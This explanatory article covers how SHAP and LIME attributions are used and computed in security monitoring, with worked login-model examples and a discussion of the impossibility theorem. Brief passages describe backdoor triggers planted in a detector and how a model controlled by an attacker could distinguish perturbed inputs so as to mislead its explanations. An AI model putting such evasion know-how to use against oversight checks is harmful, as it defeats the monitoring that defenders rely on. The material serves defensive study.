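# SHAP and LIME in security monitoring: what feature attributions can detect, what they miss and how they can be misled

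## What SHAP and LIME are asked to do in security monitoring

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Each takes a model and one input, and returns a score for every feature of that input. A feature is one measured property, such as the hour of a login or the number of failed passwords before it. The score estimates how much that feature raised or lowered the model's output. Security teams run models over logins, network traffic, files and system logs to find attacks, but a typical model returns only a number, with no reason for it. SHAP and LIME provide scores that teams can use in place of a reason.

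Suppose an attacker phishes an employee's single sign-on credentials, logs in to the web console of the company's security software and starts disabling its detections. A credential check finds nothing wrong because the account and password are valid. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the security company CrowdStrike runs to catch this kind of abuse on its own platform. The system estimates how usual each attribute of a user's device is for that user, so someone who has only ever used Chrome gets a low value on their first day with Firefox. It adds information about the IP address, the customer, the actions taken in the console and any open investigation. An anomaly detector then repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to events that take only a few splits to separate from the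 rest.

When the system flags an event, an investigator sees the ten features that SHAP ranks as contributing most to the anomaly score. In the example that Drew and colleagues print, the list included a browser fingerprint that was improbable for that IP address, a suspicious browser, and a console action that they identify only as event 13. Without the list, the investigator would have five data sources and one score, and would not know whether to open the browser records, the IP history or the action log first.

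The SHAP list explains only the anomaly score. The final risk score, which determines whether anyone sees the event, combines the anomaly score with five others based on experts' rankings of risk factors, and investigators get a separate breakdown of those five. Drew and colleagues point out that a rare but legitimate corporate VPN can raise the anomaly score. A SHAP list with that VPN at the top would then explain the score correctly but would not be evidence of an attack.

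Commercial fraud products give analysts a similar view. AWS's *Prevent account takeover at login with the new Account Takeover Insights model* describes a service that scores each login from 0 to 1000. The customer's own rules turn the score into an action. In the worked example, the rules approve logins scoring below 855, require further proof of identity from 855 and refuse logins from 950. AWS (2022) announced that analysts can also see the input variables ranked by impact, each with a rating from 0 to 5 and a sign showing whether it raised or lowered the risk. The announcement does not name the method behind the ranking, and AWS's *PredictionExplanations* notes that the service closed to new customers on November 7, 2025. Transmit Security's *Solving AI's Black-Box Problem with Explainable AI and SHAP Values* describes a product that recommends whether to deny, challenge, allow or trust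 a request and lists the top reasons, which it calculates with SHAP.

### What a feature attribution is

These analysts receive feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to one model output. Each contribution is measured from a starting point, as can be seen in a login detector that Kushwaha, Nandakumar and colleagues built at Deloitte. *Lateral Movement Detection Using User Behavioral Analysis* (2022) describes the detector. Lateral movement is the stage of an attack in which an intruder who already controls one machine logs in remotely to others. The detector's features include the number of failed remote logins from the same machine in the past hour, the share of the account's earlier logins that came from that machine, and the share that fell within an hour of the present time of day.

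For a flagged login, a SHAP chart starts at the model's average prediction over a test set. Each feature's score then raises or lowers that figure until it reaches the probability the model gave this login. A midnight login by someone who works mornings might raise the probability, and a familiar machine might lower it. A different starting point would change the scores, even with the same model and login. Attribution methods therefore need a baseline, a reference input or set of reference inputs that supplies a feature's value when the method treats that feature as absent.

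*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction from any classifier by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near that input and using the coefficients as feature scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other existing methods share one form, in which the scores add up to an approximation of the model's output. It also proposed SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is their average contribution to the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

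### Where the two methods stand among explanations

A security team could avoid needing SHAP or LIME by building a model that people can read directly. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023), a survey and evaluation of explanation methods for security, gives the example of a decision tree, whose branches an analyst can follow from the input to the verdict. It contrasts this with post-hoc methods, such as SHAP and LIME, which describe a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. Security teams have mostly chosen post-hoc explanation because complex networks often perform better on raw data such as system logs.

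CrowdStrike's system contains both an opaque model and a readable one. The anomaly detector needs SHAP, while the risk scores are sums of factors that experts ranked by hand. Drew and colleagues chose this formula partly so that maintainers and investigators could follow it. The difference matters when something goes wrong. People can check a readable model directly, but a post-hoc explanation is computed separately from the model's output and can misdescribe a model that works well or sound plausible when the model is faulty.

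Explanations can also be local, covering one output, or global, describing the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues tie this distinction to two decisions: whether to act on a particular prediction, and whether to put the model into service. LIME addresses the first directly. For the second, they propose picking a set of representative predictions and reading their explanations. Kushwaha and colleagues present both levels, with a chart for each flagged login and an overall ranking of features. They showed the ranking to Deloitte's security experts to check that the model weighted the features as a person hunting for intruders would.

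Global and local explanations can't replace each other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, a feature can matter a great deal across a model and hardly at all for a particular input, or the reverse. A global ranking is especially weak on rare cases, since deciding one login in a million barely changes a feature's average attribution.

Finally, some methods only query a model, while others read its internals. LIME sends the model altered copies of an input, called perturbed inputs, and records how the output changes. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any model, which makes it model-agnostic. Model-specific methods use the structure of one type of model, usually to save time. SHAP has versions of both kinds. Lundberg and Lee describe Kernel SHAP, which only sends queries, and Deep SHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network. For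 a security team, the choice often depends on access. A company that rents a detector from a vendor can usually query it but cannot read its weights, while the vendor can do both.

### Four jobs for the same scores

The most familiar use of attributions in security is the ranked list of features shown beside an alert. Much of this work happens in a security operations centre, the team that receives alerts from across an organisation and decides which ones need a response. Many of the alerts come from an intrusion detection system, software that classifies network traffic or system events as normal or suspicious. Bhusal and colleagues give the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries one network port after another to see which are open. If the scores highlight a large number of brief connections with few successful logins, they match what an analyst knows about port scans, which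 gives the analyst some reason to believe the alert. The analyst assumes the model is broadly sound and wants to know what happened on the network, so a fair test is whether people decide better or faster with the scores than without them.

Attribution scores can also be used to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. One example is a malicious file with a few harmless-looking additions that lead the model to classify it as benign. The model's output looks ordinary, and the defender cannot rely on it. Defenders hope that the alteration also disturbs the pattern of attributions, because the model has based its verdict on unusual features, and that a second program can detect the change. Bhusal and colleagues describe a version for images that rejects an input according to how widely its scores are spread.

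Using attributions to detect hostile inputs also requires computing them for the traffic that the model passed, which is nearly all of it. Kushwaha and colleagues compute explanations only for logins that the model has flagged, reasoning that nobody would report a benign login to an operator. That is sensible for explaining alerts, but it can't catch evasion, because an attacker who evades the model triggers no alert and no attributions are computed.

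Teams also compute attributions over weeks or months to see whether a deployed model has begun to depend on different features, a change called attribution drift. Suppose a company moves all its staff onto a new VPN. Everyone now appears to log in from the same few addresses, and a login model that relied on IP history starts to rely on other features. The team is checking whether the model still fits the conditions in which it runs, and drift can appear even when no single login is suspect and nobody has done anything wrong.

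Tracking changes in attributions is appealing because it needs no confirmed attacks. Drew and colleagues could assemble only 28 known cases of abuse for their historical corpus, too few for a team to track accuracy from week to week, but a team can compute attributions every day. However, new user habits, a broken data feed, a new attacker tactic and a deliberate update to the model can all produce the same change in attributions.

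The remaining job is to check the model itself for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data can score well in testing and still be useless in a hospital. The fault would be very hard to find from the model's predictions alone, but an explanation that ranks the ID number near the top reveals it. Bhusal and colleagues describe a similar check in security, where a developer confirms that a malware classifier relies on properties of malware and not on incidental features of the files in its training set.

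Hidden dependence can also be deliberate. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a login model might approve any session that carries one odd browser string. This is much harder to find than the dependence on the patient number, which shows up in ordinary predictions, so that explaining a handful of them may be enough. The browser string affects only the sessions that contain it, and a defender may explain a thousand ordinary logins without seeing its effect.

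### Why success at one job proves little about another

Suppose the browser version is at the top of an alert's list of feature attributions. An intruder may be using a machine that the account's owner does not have, or someone may have crafted the request to steer the model. The browser's maker may also have released an update the night before that the model has not been adjusted for, or the model may have learned to treat an irrelevant version number as a sign of attack. The attribution scores could be identical in all four cases, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a call to the account's owner, a look at other users' logins that morning, or a test of the model with the version number changed.

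The jobs also need different things from the scores. If an attribution method always ranked failed passwords and odd hours highest, many analysts would find it sensible regardless of what the model relied on, but it would not help a developer look for a hidden cue. A pattern of scores spread over thousands of pixels might separate altered images from clean ones very well and still mean nothing to a person. Monitoring for drift can tolerate a good deal of random error in individual scores because averaging over many inputs reduces it, but an analyst with one alert can't average the error away.

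Explanations of individual alerts can also help people find faults in the detection system. During a trial run at CrowdStrike, investigators reading these explanations noticed that certain features kept appearing in false alarms, and the team changed or removed some of the risk factors as a result. But this fault appeared often and nobody had tried to hide it, so the example does not show that reading alert explanations would also uncover a backdoor.

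All four jobs become harder against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and plans around it. Drew and colleagues withhold the details of many of their features because the system is live and a full description would help people evade it. The ranked lists need the same care, because each one shows the features that an attacker would have to change.

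## How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

A small login model can illustrate how both methods work. It has three yes-or-no features: N means the device is new for this account, V means the session includes a large download, and T means the login happens at night. The output is a risk between 0 and 1. The risk is 0.10 with none of the features, 0.20 with only a new device, 0.30 with only a large download, and 0.90 with both. T never changes the output. The login to explain has all three features, so its risk is 0.90.

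N adds 0.10 when there is no large download and 0.60 when there is one. An attribution method has to turn these two effects into one score for N, and LIME and SHAP do this differently.

### LIME: a linear fit to nearby inputs

LIME makes its perturbed copies of the login by switching some features off. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original login, so errors on those copies count for more when it fits its linear model to the outputs.

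Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the model, x is the input to explain, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on how many features may have a nonzero coefficient. The loss measures how badly g matches f near x:

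$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

Each z is a perturbed copy, and z' is the list of ones and zeros recording which features the copy keeps. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ determines how fast a copy's weight falls as that distance grows.

For the login, we can leave out T because it changes nothing. That leaves four possible copies. Suppose the weights are 1 for the original, 0.5 for each copy with one feature switched off, and 0.1 for the copy with both switched off.

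| Copy | Model output | Weight | Output of the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| N and V | 0.90 | 1 | 0.87 |
| N only | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| V only | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.1 | −0.23 |

The linear model is a + bN + cV. Setting the derivatives of the weighted squared error to zero gives three equations:

$$2.1a+1.5b+1.5c=1.16$$
$$1.5a+1.5b+1.0c=1.00$$
$$1.5a+1.0b+1.5c=1.05$$

Subtracting the third from the second shows that c is 0.10 more than b, and solving for all three gives a = −0.23, b = 0.50 and c = 0.60. LIME therefore scores N at 0.50 and V at 0.60.

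The two scores add up to 1.10, although the risk rose by only 0.80 from the empty login to this one. LIME's scores are slopes near this login, so they need not add up to the total change in risk. The empty copy carries little weight in the fit, so the fit is close to the model near the actual login but far off for the empty one, where it gives an impossible risk of −0.23.

The scores also depend on the weights. The same fit would give N 0.60 and V 0.70 if the empty copy had weight 0, and 0.35 and 0.45 if it had weight 1. In practice the kernel width controls the weights, and no value is obviously right. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that the default in LIME's code is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, and suggests that the developers may have picked it because it worked well in their experiments. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models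 on Tabular Data* (2026) used a fixed width of 0.1, with 200 copies made by adding random noise to the input.

LIME can treat a numerical feature, such as a byte count, as a set of ranges or as a continuous value. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's library by default sorts each numerical feature into four bins, each with a quarter of the training values, and fits the linear model to bin membership. With binning turned off, as in that study's main comparison, each coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature. An analyst who sees a LIME score of 0.2 for "bytes sent" therefore needs to know which setting was used, because the score could describe the effect of being in the top quarter or of a transfer one standard deviation larger.

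Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be unable to faithfully fit a classifier that is strongly curved even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user. That would help here, since a single error of 0.33 on the empty copy is a sign that N and V interact.

### Shapley values: an average over joining orders

SHAP instead divides the rise from 0.10 to 0.90 among the features. If the features join one at a time, each is credited with the amount it adds to the output when it joins. Three features can join in six orders.

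| Joining order | N adds | V adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, V, T | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| N, T, V | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| T, N, V | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| V, N, T | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| V, T, N | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| T, V, N | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.45** | **0** |

The averages are the Shapley values. The usual formula gets the same result by grouping together the orders in which the same features come before feature i:

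$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

D is the set of all d features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For N, the possible sets S are the empty set, {V}, {T} and {V, T}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding N to these sets raises the output by 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.60, respectively, so the weighted sum is again 0.35.

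The scores add up to 0.80 because every row of the table goes from 0.10 to 0.90. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory. It is one of four axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the payoff that satisfies all four. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that add the same amount in every context. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never adds anything, such as T. Additivity requires that if a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

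Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of axioms. They replace symmetry and additivity with consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. They show that LIME's usual weights break completeness, consistency or both. They also checked the axioms against people's intuitions. One toy model gave a sickness score of 5 for a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both together. Each symptom adds 5 if it joins first and subtracts 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. When 30 people assigned credit themselves, their answers were much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's. This is mild support for the axioms, since dividing credit between two symptoms is very different from an analyst's task of reading a list of network features.

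For this login, LIME and SHAP both rank V above N, but their scores measure different things. SHAP attributes 0.35 of the 0.80 rise in risk to the new device (N), averaged over feature orders. LIME's 0.50 for N describes how steeply the fitted line changes when N is switched off near this login, so an analyst can't read it as a share of the rise.

The Shapley formula takes a lot of computation because it needs v(S) for every subset of the features, which means 2^d values for d features. Three features need 8 values. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) tests a PDF malware detector with 135 features, which would need about 4 × 10^40. SHAP's variants avoid that calculation in different ways.

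### Kernel, Tree and Deep SHAP

Kernel SHAP uses LIME's machinery with different weights. Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted linear fit returns the Shapley values if there is no complexity penalty and each copy z' has the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where |z'| is the number of features it keeps. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, so the fit has to match the model exactly at both. In the login example, that forces the scores of N and V to add up to 0.80. The two one-feature copies have equal weights. Alone, N adds 0.10 and V adds 0.20, which leaves 0.50 to assign, and the smallest total error comes from splitting it evenly. The result is 0.35 and 0.45, as before. The important difference from LIME is that Kernel SHAP gives the empty input as much weight as the real one.

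An exact regression fit still needs every subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Kernel SHAP therefore fits to a random sample of subsets while holding the scores to the required sum, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, so two runs on the same login can give different scores. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) found that drawing each subset together with its complement reduced the error, and that adding 100 irrelevant features to a ten-feature data set made the estimates converge more slowly. The slower convergence is relevant to security data, which often has many features that rarely matter. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* turned off Kernel SHAP's automatic feature selection, a library default, because it can set scores to exactly zero and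 break the sum that completeness requires.

Tree SHAP works only on decision trees and ensembles of them. It uses the fact that each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, usually a handful. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that follows all feature subsets down the tree at once, tracking what share of them reaches each leaf. Because SHAP scores are additive, the scores for an ensemble are the combined scores of its trees. The running time grows as TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, that is about 230,000 steps, whether the model has 20 features or 135.

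Tree SHAP has two versions, which can give different scores. Suppose a tree first tests for a new device, and that feature, N, is absent. Path-dependent Tree SHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training logins went each way. Interventional Tree SHAP takes values for N from a set of background logins. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that the interventional version depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, whereas the path-dependent version also depends on how the ensemble is built. One setting in the library selects the version, and in 2023 the default was interventional. Chen and colleagues single out the interventional version because it estimates its target quantity without random error or bias, which is rare among methods for nonlinear models.

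Deep SHAP is for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the input and on a reference input and compares each unit's activation. If a unit's activation rises by 3 and the output rises by 6 as a result, the unit gets a multiplier of 2. DeepLIFT passes these multipliers backwards, layer by layer, until they reach the features. Deep SHAP computes the multipliers from the Shapley values of small components of the network, then chains them together as if the network were linear between components. The scores add up to the correct total, and repeated runs give the same scores, but Chen and colleagues class the individual scores as biased estimates of the Shapley values.

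A study described as using "SHAP" may have used any of these algorithms. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses the library's Deep SHAP implementation to explain a neural network, while Warnecke and colleagues use Kernel SHAP. If one study finds SHAP stable and another finds it unstable, the reason may be that they used different algorithms.

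### Integrated gradients and occlusion

Two other methods appear in many of the same comparisons. Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, removes one feature, leaves the others unchanged, and records how far the output falls. The login's risk drops from 0.90 to 0.30 without N and to 0.20 without V, so N scores 0.60 and V scores 0.70. These scores add up to 1.30 because occlusion counts the interaction between N and V twice. LIME gives the same scores when the empty copy has no weight.

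*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) groups occlusion and Shapley values as methods that remove features and combine the resulting model outputs. They differ in which subsets of features they use. Occlusion needs only d + 1 model outputs for d features, but it fails when features are redundant. For example, if two log entries are present and either is enough to trigger an alarm, removing just one leaves the alarm on. Both entries therefore score zero, and the scores show the analyst no cause for the alarm. Shapley values would split the credit equally between the two entries.

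Integrated gradients uses the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x' to the input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral in steps, typically 64 in the tests by Warnecke and colleagues. The scores satisfy completeness and don't vary between runs, but the model has to be differentiable, which excludes decision trees.

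The login model can be written as the smooth function 0.10 + 0.10N + 0.20V + 0.50NV. At a fraction α of the way along the line, the slope for N is 0.10 + 0.50α, which averages 0.35. The slope for V averages 0.45, so integrated gradients matches the Shapley values. Another smooth function, 0.10 + 0.10N + 0.20V + 0.50N²V, gives the same output for every real login, but its scores are 0.43 for N and 0.37 for V, which reverses the ranking. The scores change even though the two functions differ only for inputs that no login can contain, such as a device that is half new. This is a drawback for yes-or-no features, which are common in malware detection.

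### What the choice of baseline does to the scores

The worked example assumes that an absent feature has the value "no". Many implementations use a baseline of all zeros, but whether zero is neutral depends on how the data is coded.

Suppose the developers had stored the device feature as "known device" instead of "new device". The all-zero baseline would then be a login from a new device with no large download, which has a risk of 0.20. The login being explained also comes from a new device, so its device feature matches the baseline and scores 0, and V gets the whole difference of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The new device's share of the explanation drops from nearly half to zero, although the model and the login are the same as before. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with a linear model, where swapping the codes for male and female changes the score for gender from 0 to −10.

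A zero baseline can also leave a method with nothing to explain. Warnecke and colleagues tested an Android malware detector whose features are mostly permissions, function calls and web addresses that an app either has or lacks. Switching features off often makes a malicious app look benign, but it seldom makes a benign one look malicious. They judged that a usable explanation needs about 5% of the perturbed copies to change verdict, and only 31% of benign apps met that standard. In one case SHAP returned a list of zeros. This limits coverage, the share of inputs that a method can explain, and the files affected are the ones a defender would examine when looking for missed malware. A baseline taken from malicious apps would probably help.

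The usual alternative to a single baseline is a set of background rows. The method fills in absent features from each row and averages the results. If half the background logins come from known devices and half from new ones, and none includes a large download, the starting risk is 0.15. N then scores 0.175 and V scores 0.575, each halfway between its two earlier scores. They add up to 0.75, the difference between 0.15 and 0.90.

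Even with averaging, somebody has to pick the background rows. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) notes that SHAP tutorials often take the first 100 training rows, and that a small random sample can miss less common values. In a log where one login in a thousand is an attack, 100 random rows contain no attack about nine times out of ten. That may be what the team wants, since comparing a login with ordinary ones explains why it is unusual. Comparing it with earlier alerts would explain why it is worse than other alerts. A background drawn from the user's own history would explain why it is odd for that user, and a company-wide sample would explain why it is odd for the company. Each comparison is reasonable, but an analyst who doesn't know which one the chart uses can easily misread it.

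### Filling in absent features independently or conditionally

Using background rows also requires deciding whether the values that fill the gaps should depend on the features still present. Independent filling takes values for the absent features from the background regardless of those features, and many papers call the resulting scores marginal or interventional Shapley values. Conditional filling uses only values that are plausible given the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree when the features are statistically independent and generally differ otherwise.

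Suppose every large download at a company is a nightly backup and nobody else works at night, so V and T always occur together. Suppose also that a quarter of logins are backups, all from known devices. The average risk is 0.15 and a backup login has a risk of 0.30, so the difference of 0.15 must be divided between V and T.

With independent filling, knowing that it is night doesn't change the values used for V. The expected risk stays at 0.15 until V is added, so V scores 0.15 and T scores 0. With conditional filling, a night-time login must be a backup, so adding T alone raises the expected risk to 0.30, just as adding V alone does. Whichever is added first gets the full 0.15, so each averages 0.075, even though the model doesn't use T.

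This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the payoff v(S), and T changes the payoff under conditional filling. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about the payoff with axioms about the model. Descriptions of SHAP often present the dummy axiom as a guarantee that features the model doesn't use score zero, but that is true only with independent filling or a fixed baseline.

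Researchers have not settled which kind is better. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that fixed baselines and independent filling give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the structure of the data. Chen and colleagues consider both kinds useful, because conditional scores can show that a model has access to information through correlated features, while marginal scores show which columns the model uses. For most security work, marginal scores seem the better default. An analyst who sees T in a list of conditional scores may conclude that the attacker chose the hour to stay hidden, or that the model would have been less likely to raise an alert at noon, and the second conclusion is wrong for this model.

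Conditional filling is also difficult in practice because it requires an estimate of how every group of features depends on every other group. Looking for background rows that match the login exactly soon fails, because there may be no other row with the same address, browser and byte count. The remaining options are to assume a simple statistical distribution or to train another model to supply the values, and both introduce errors that are hard to measure. The original SHAP paper defines its scores with conditional filling, then assumes that features are independent so that the scores can be computed. Much of what people call SHAP therefore estimates something other than what the paper defines.

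### Why perturbed inputs are often unlike real data

Filling in each feature independently breaks the dependencies between features, as *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes. In the backup example, the method has to query the model about a night-time login with no large download, which the company has never had. With network data, the perturbed input can be impossible. A connection record might include the number of packets and the number of bytes. If the byte count comes from a video stream and the packet count from a short test message, the perturbed input has two packets carrying 40 megabytes, which no network could produce. LIME has the same problem when it adds noise to each feature separately, and it can also generate negative counts.

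The model still returns an output for such an input, but its training data contained nothing similar, so training did not determine what that output should be. Two detectors could return the same output for every connection the company has recorded but different outputs for the impossible ones, and SHAP would then give them different scores for the same alert. An attacker who controls the model can exploit this, because a program can learn to distinguish perturbed inputs from genuine ones.

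Unrealistic perturbed inputs can help show which features a model uses. If V and T always change together in realistic data, that data cannot reveal which of them the model relies on, whereas querying the model with the impossible night-time login shows that T has no effect. However, unrealistic inputs are a poor guide to how the model behaves on real traffic, and a single score is usually used both to identify the features the model uses and to describe that behaviour.

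### What the scores cost to compute

For methods that only query the model, the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of queries. LIME needs one per perturbed copy, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000. On a laptop, that took under 3 seconds for a random forest with 1,000 trees and about 10 minutes for a large image network. Kernel SHAP needs a query for every combination of a sampled subset and a background row. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* used 1,500 subsets and 40 rows, or 60,000 queries per explanation, for a model with only 12 features. Each explanation took about 2.5 seconds. Large language models need much more computation per query, and long prompts have many more features to remove.

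Methods that use a network's internals avoid most of this. Warnecke and colleagues measured the average time per input on an ordinary server without a graphics processor.

| Method | PDF malware detector (135 features) | Android malware detector (thousands of features) | Android bytecode detector (up to about 520,000 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 28 ms | 31 ms | 736 ms |
| Kernel SHAP | 425 ms | 9.05 s | 44.55 s |
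| Integrated gradients | 0.8 ms | 134 ms | 27 ms |

The real gap is wider because the times for LIME and Kernel SHAP don't include creating the perturbed copies or running the detector on them. LIME also used only 500 copies in these tests.

A few seconds per explanation is acceptable for an analyst who opens one alert, but far too slow for a team that wants to look for evasion in all the traffic the model passed. At 2.5 seconds each, a million logins would take one machine 29 days. If the detector is a tree ensemble, Tree SHAP is usually fast enough, although *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) shows that the interventional version slows down in proportion to the number of background rows. For other models, Chen and colleagues describe FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to predict the Shapley values in a single step. Most of the computation then happens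 during training, but the scores are predictions from another model, which can make mistakes on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

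## What the scores do and do not establish about a model

SHAP scores cannot distinguish the worked example's login model from a second model whose output differs only when a login has a new device (N) or a large download (V), but not both.

| Features present | Interacting model (the original) | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| N only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| V only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
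| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley values (N, V)** | **0.35, 0.45** | **0.35, 0.45** |

In the additive model, N always adds 0.35 and V always adds 0.45. In the interacting model, those figures are only averages.

Suppose the team raises an alert at 0.5, and an analyst wants to know whether the alert would have appeared if the employee had used their usual laptop. The risk would drop to 0.30 in the interacting model, which would clear the alert, but only to 0.55 in the additive model, which would not. Both models give the same SHAP scores, so the scores alone can't tell the analyst whether the alert would have appeared. Sarpong and Commey say the interventional Shapley value shows how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. In the interacting model that change is 0.60, but the score is 0.35 because it also averages in N's effect when there is no large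 download.

Any other model with the same outputs for "neither" and "both" produces the same two scores if its output for V alone is 0.10 higher than for N alone. For example, if N alone gave 0.85 and V alone gave 0.95, N would still score 0.35, yet removing the new device would raise the risk from 0.90 to 0.95. A positive score therefore doesn't establish that removing the feature from this login would lower the risk.

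LIME does distinguish the two models in the table. It fits the additive model exactly, with scores of 0.35 and 0.45, and gives scores of 0.50 and 0.60 for the interacting model. Occlusion also distinguishes them, because it measures the change the analyst is asking about.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends far beyond toy models. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME's scores need not add up as completeness requires, so the theorem does not cover it.

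The theorem treats reading an explanation as a statistical test. An analyst sees only the scores for one input and must decide between two possible behaviours of the model nearby, such as "risk rises with bytes sent" and "risk falls with bytes sent". Call the analyst's chance of being right about a falling model the sensitivity and the chance of being right about a rising model the specificity, taking the least favourable model in each case. Then, for any rule the analyst might use to read the scores,

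$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The scores are no better than random guessing in the following sense. If a rule based on them is right at least 90% of the time about every falling model, it will be right at most about 10% of the time about some rising models.

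The formal statement requires a feature that varies over a continuous range and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood the analyst cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The formal statement does not cover yes-or-no features like N, although the two login models show the same failure for them directly.

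A detector that uses one feature, the megabytes sent, illustrates the proof. If the login in question sent 40 MB and got a risk of 0.7, and the average risk over the background logins is 0.3, then completeness forces the feature's score to be 0.4. Between 35 and 45 MB, the detector's risk curve could rise, fall or stay flat, as long as it passes through 0.7 at 40 MB. If most background logins lie outside that range, the curve can be adjusted there to keep the average at 0.3, so all of these detectors get the same score. Linearity extends the construction to models with more features, because the extra features can contribute nothing and score zero.

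Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. The first is finding which way to move a feature to change the model's decision, as when an analyst asks what would have let a login pass. The second is spotting a spurious feature, one the model should not use, such as a watermark on an X-ray or a browser's version number. A near-zero score does not establish that the model does not use such a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result, an inference the theorem undermines.

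The theorem concerns the least favourable models and does not show whether training often produces them. The paper gives some evidence that misleading scores are common. In a family of one-feature curves too simple for the theorem to cover, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope of the curve at least a quarter of the time, for a certain range of baselines. The paper also reports experiments with ten networks on each of eight public data sets. The researchers moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but no better than chance on the three image sets.

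None of those data sets comes from security (the tables cover wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone), so the error rates don't transfer to a login detector. But the results suggest that the theorem isn't limited to unusual models, and an attacker who controls a model could deliberately give it the problem the theorem describes.

### Asking the model directly

The solution is to decide on a specific question and then query the model. The analyst can answer the question about the usual laptop with one query, by resubmitting the login with the device marked as known and checking whether the model returns 0.30 or 0.55.

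A numerical feature takes a few more. Suppose a team wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere as a feature moves by up to δ. It can try n random values in that range and call the model sensitive if any of them changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a test never raises a false alarm about an insensitive model, and that it catches a sensitive one with probability

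$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

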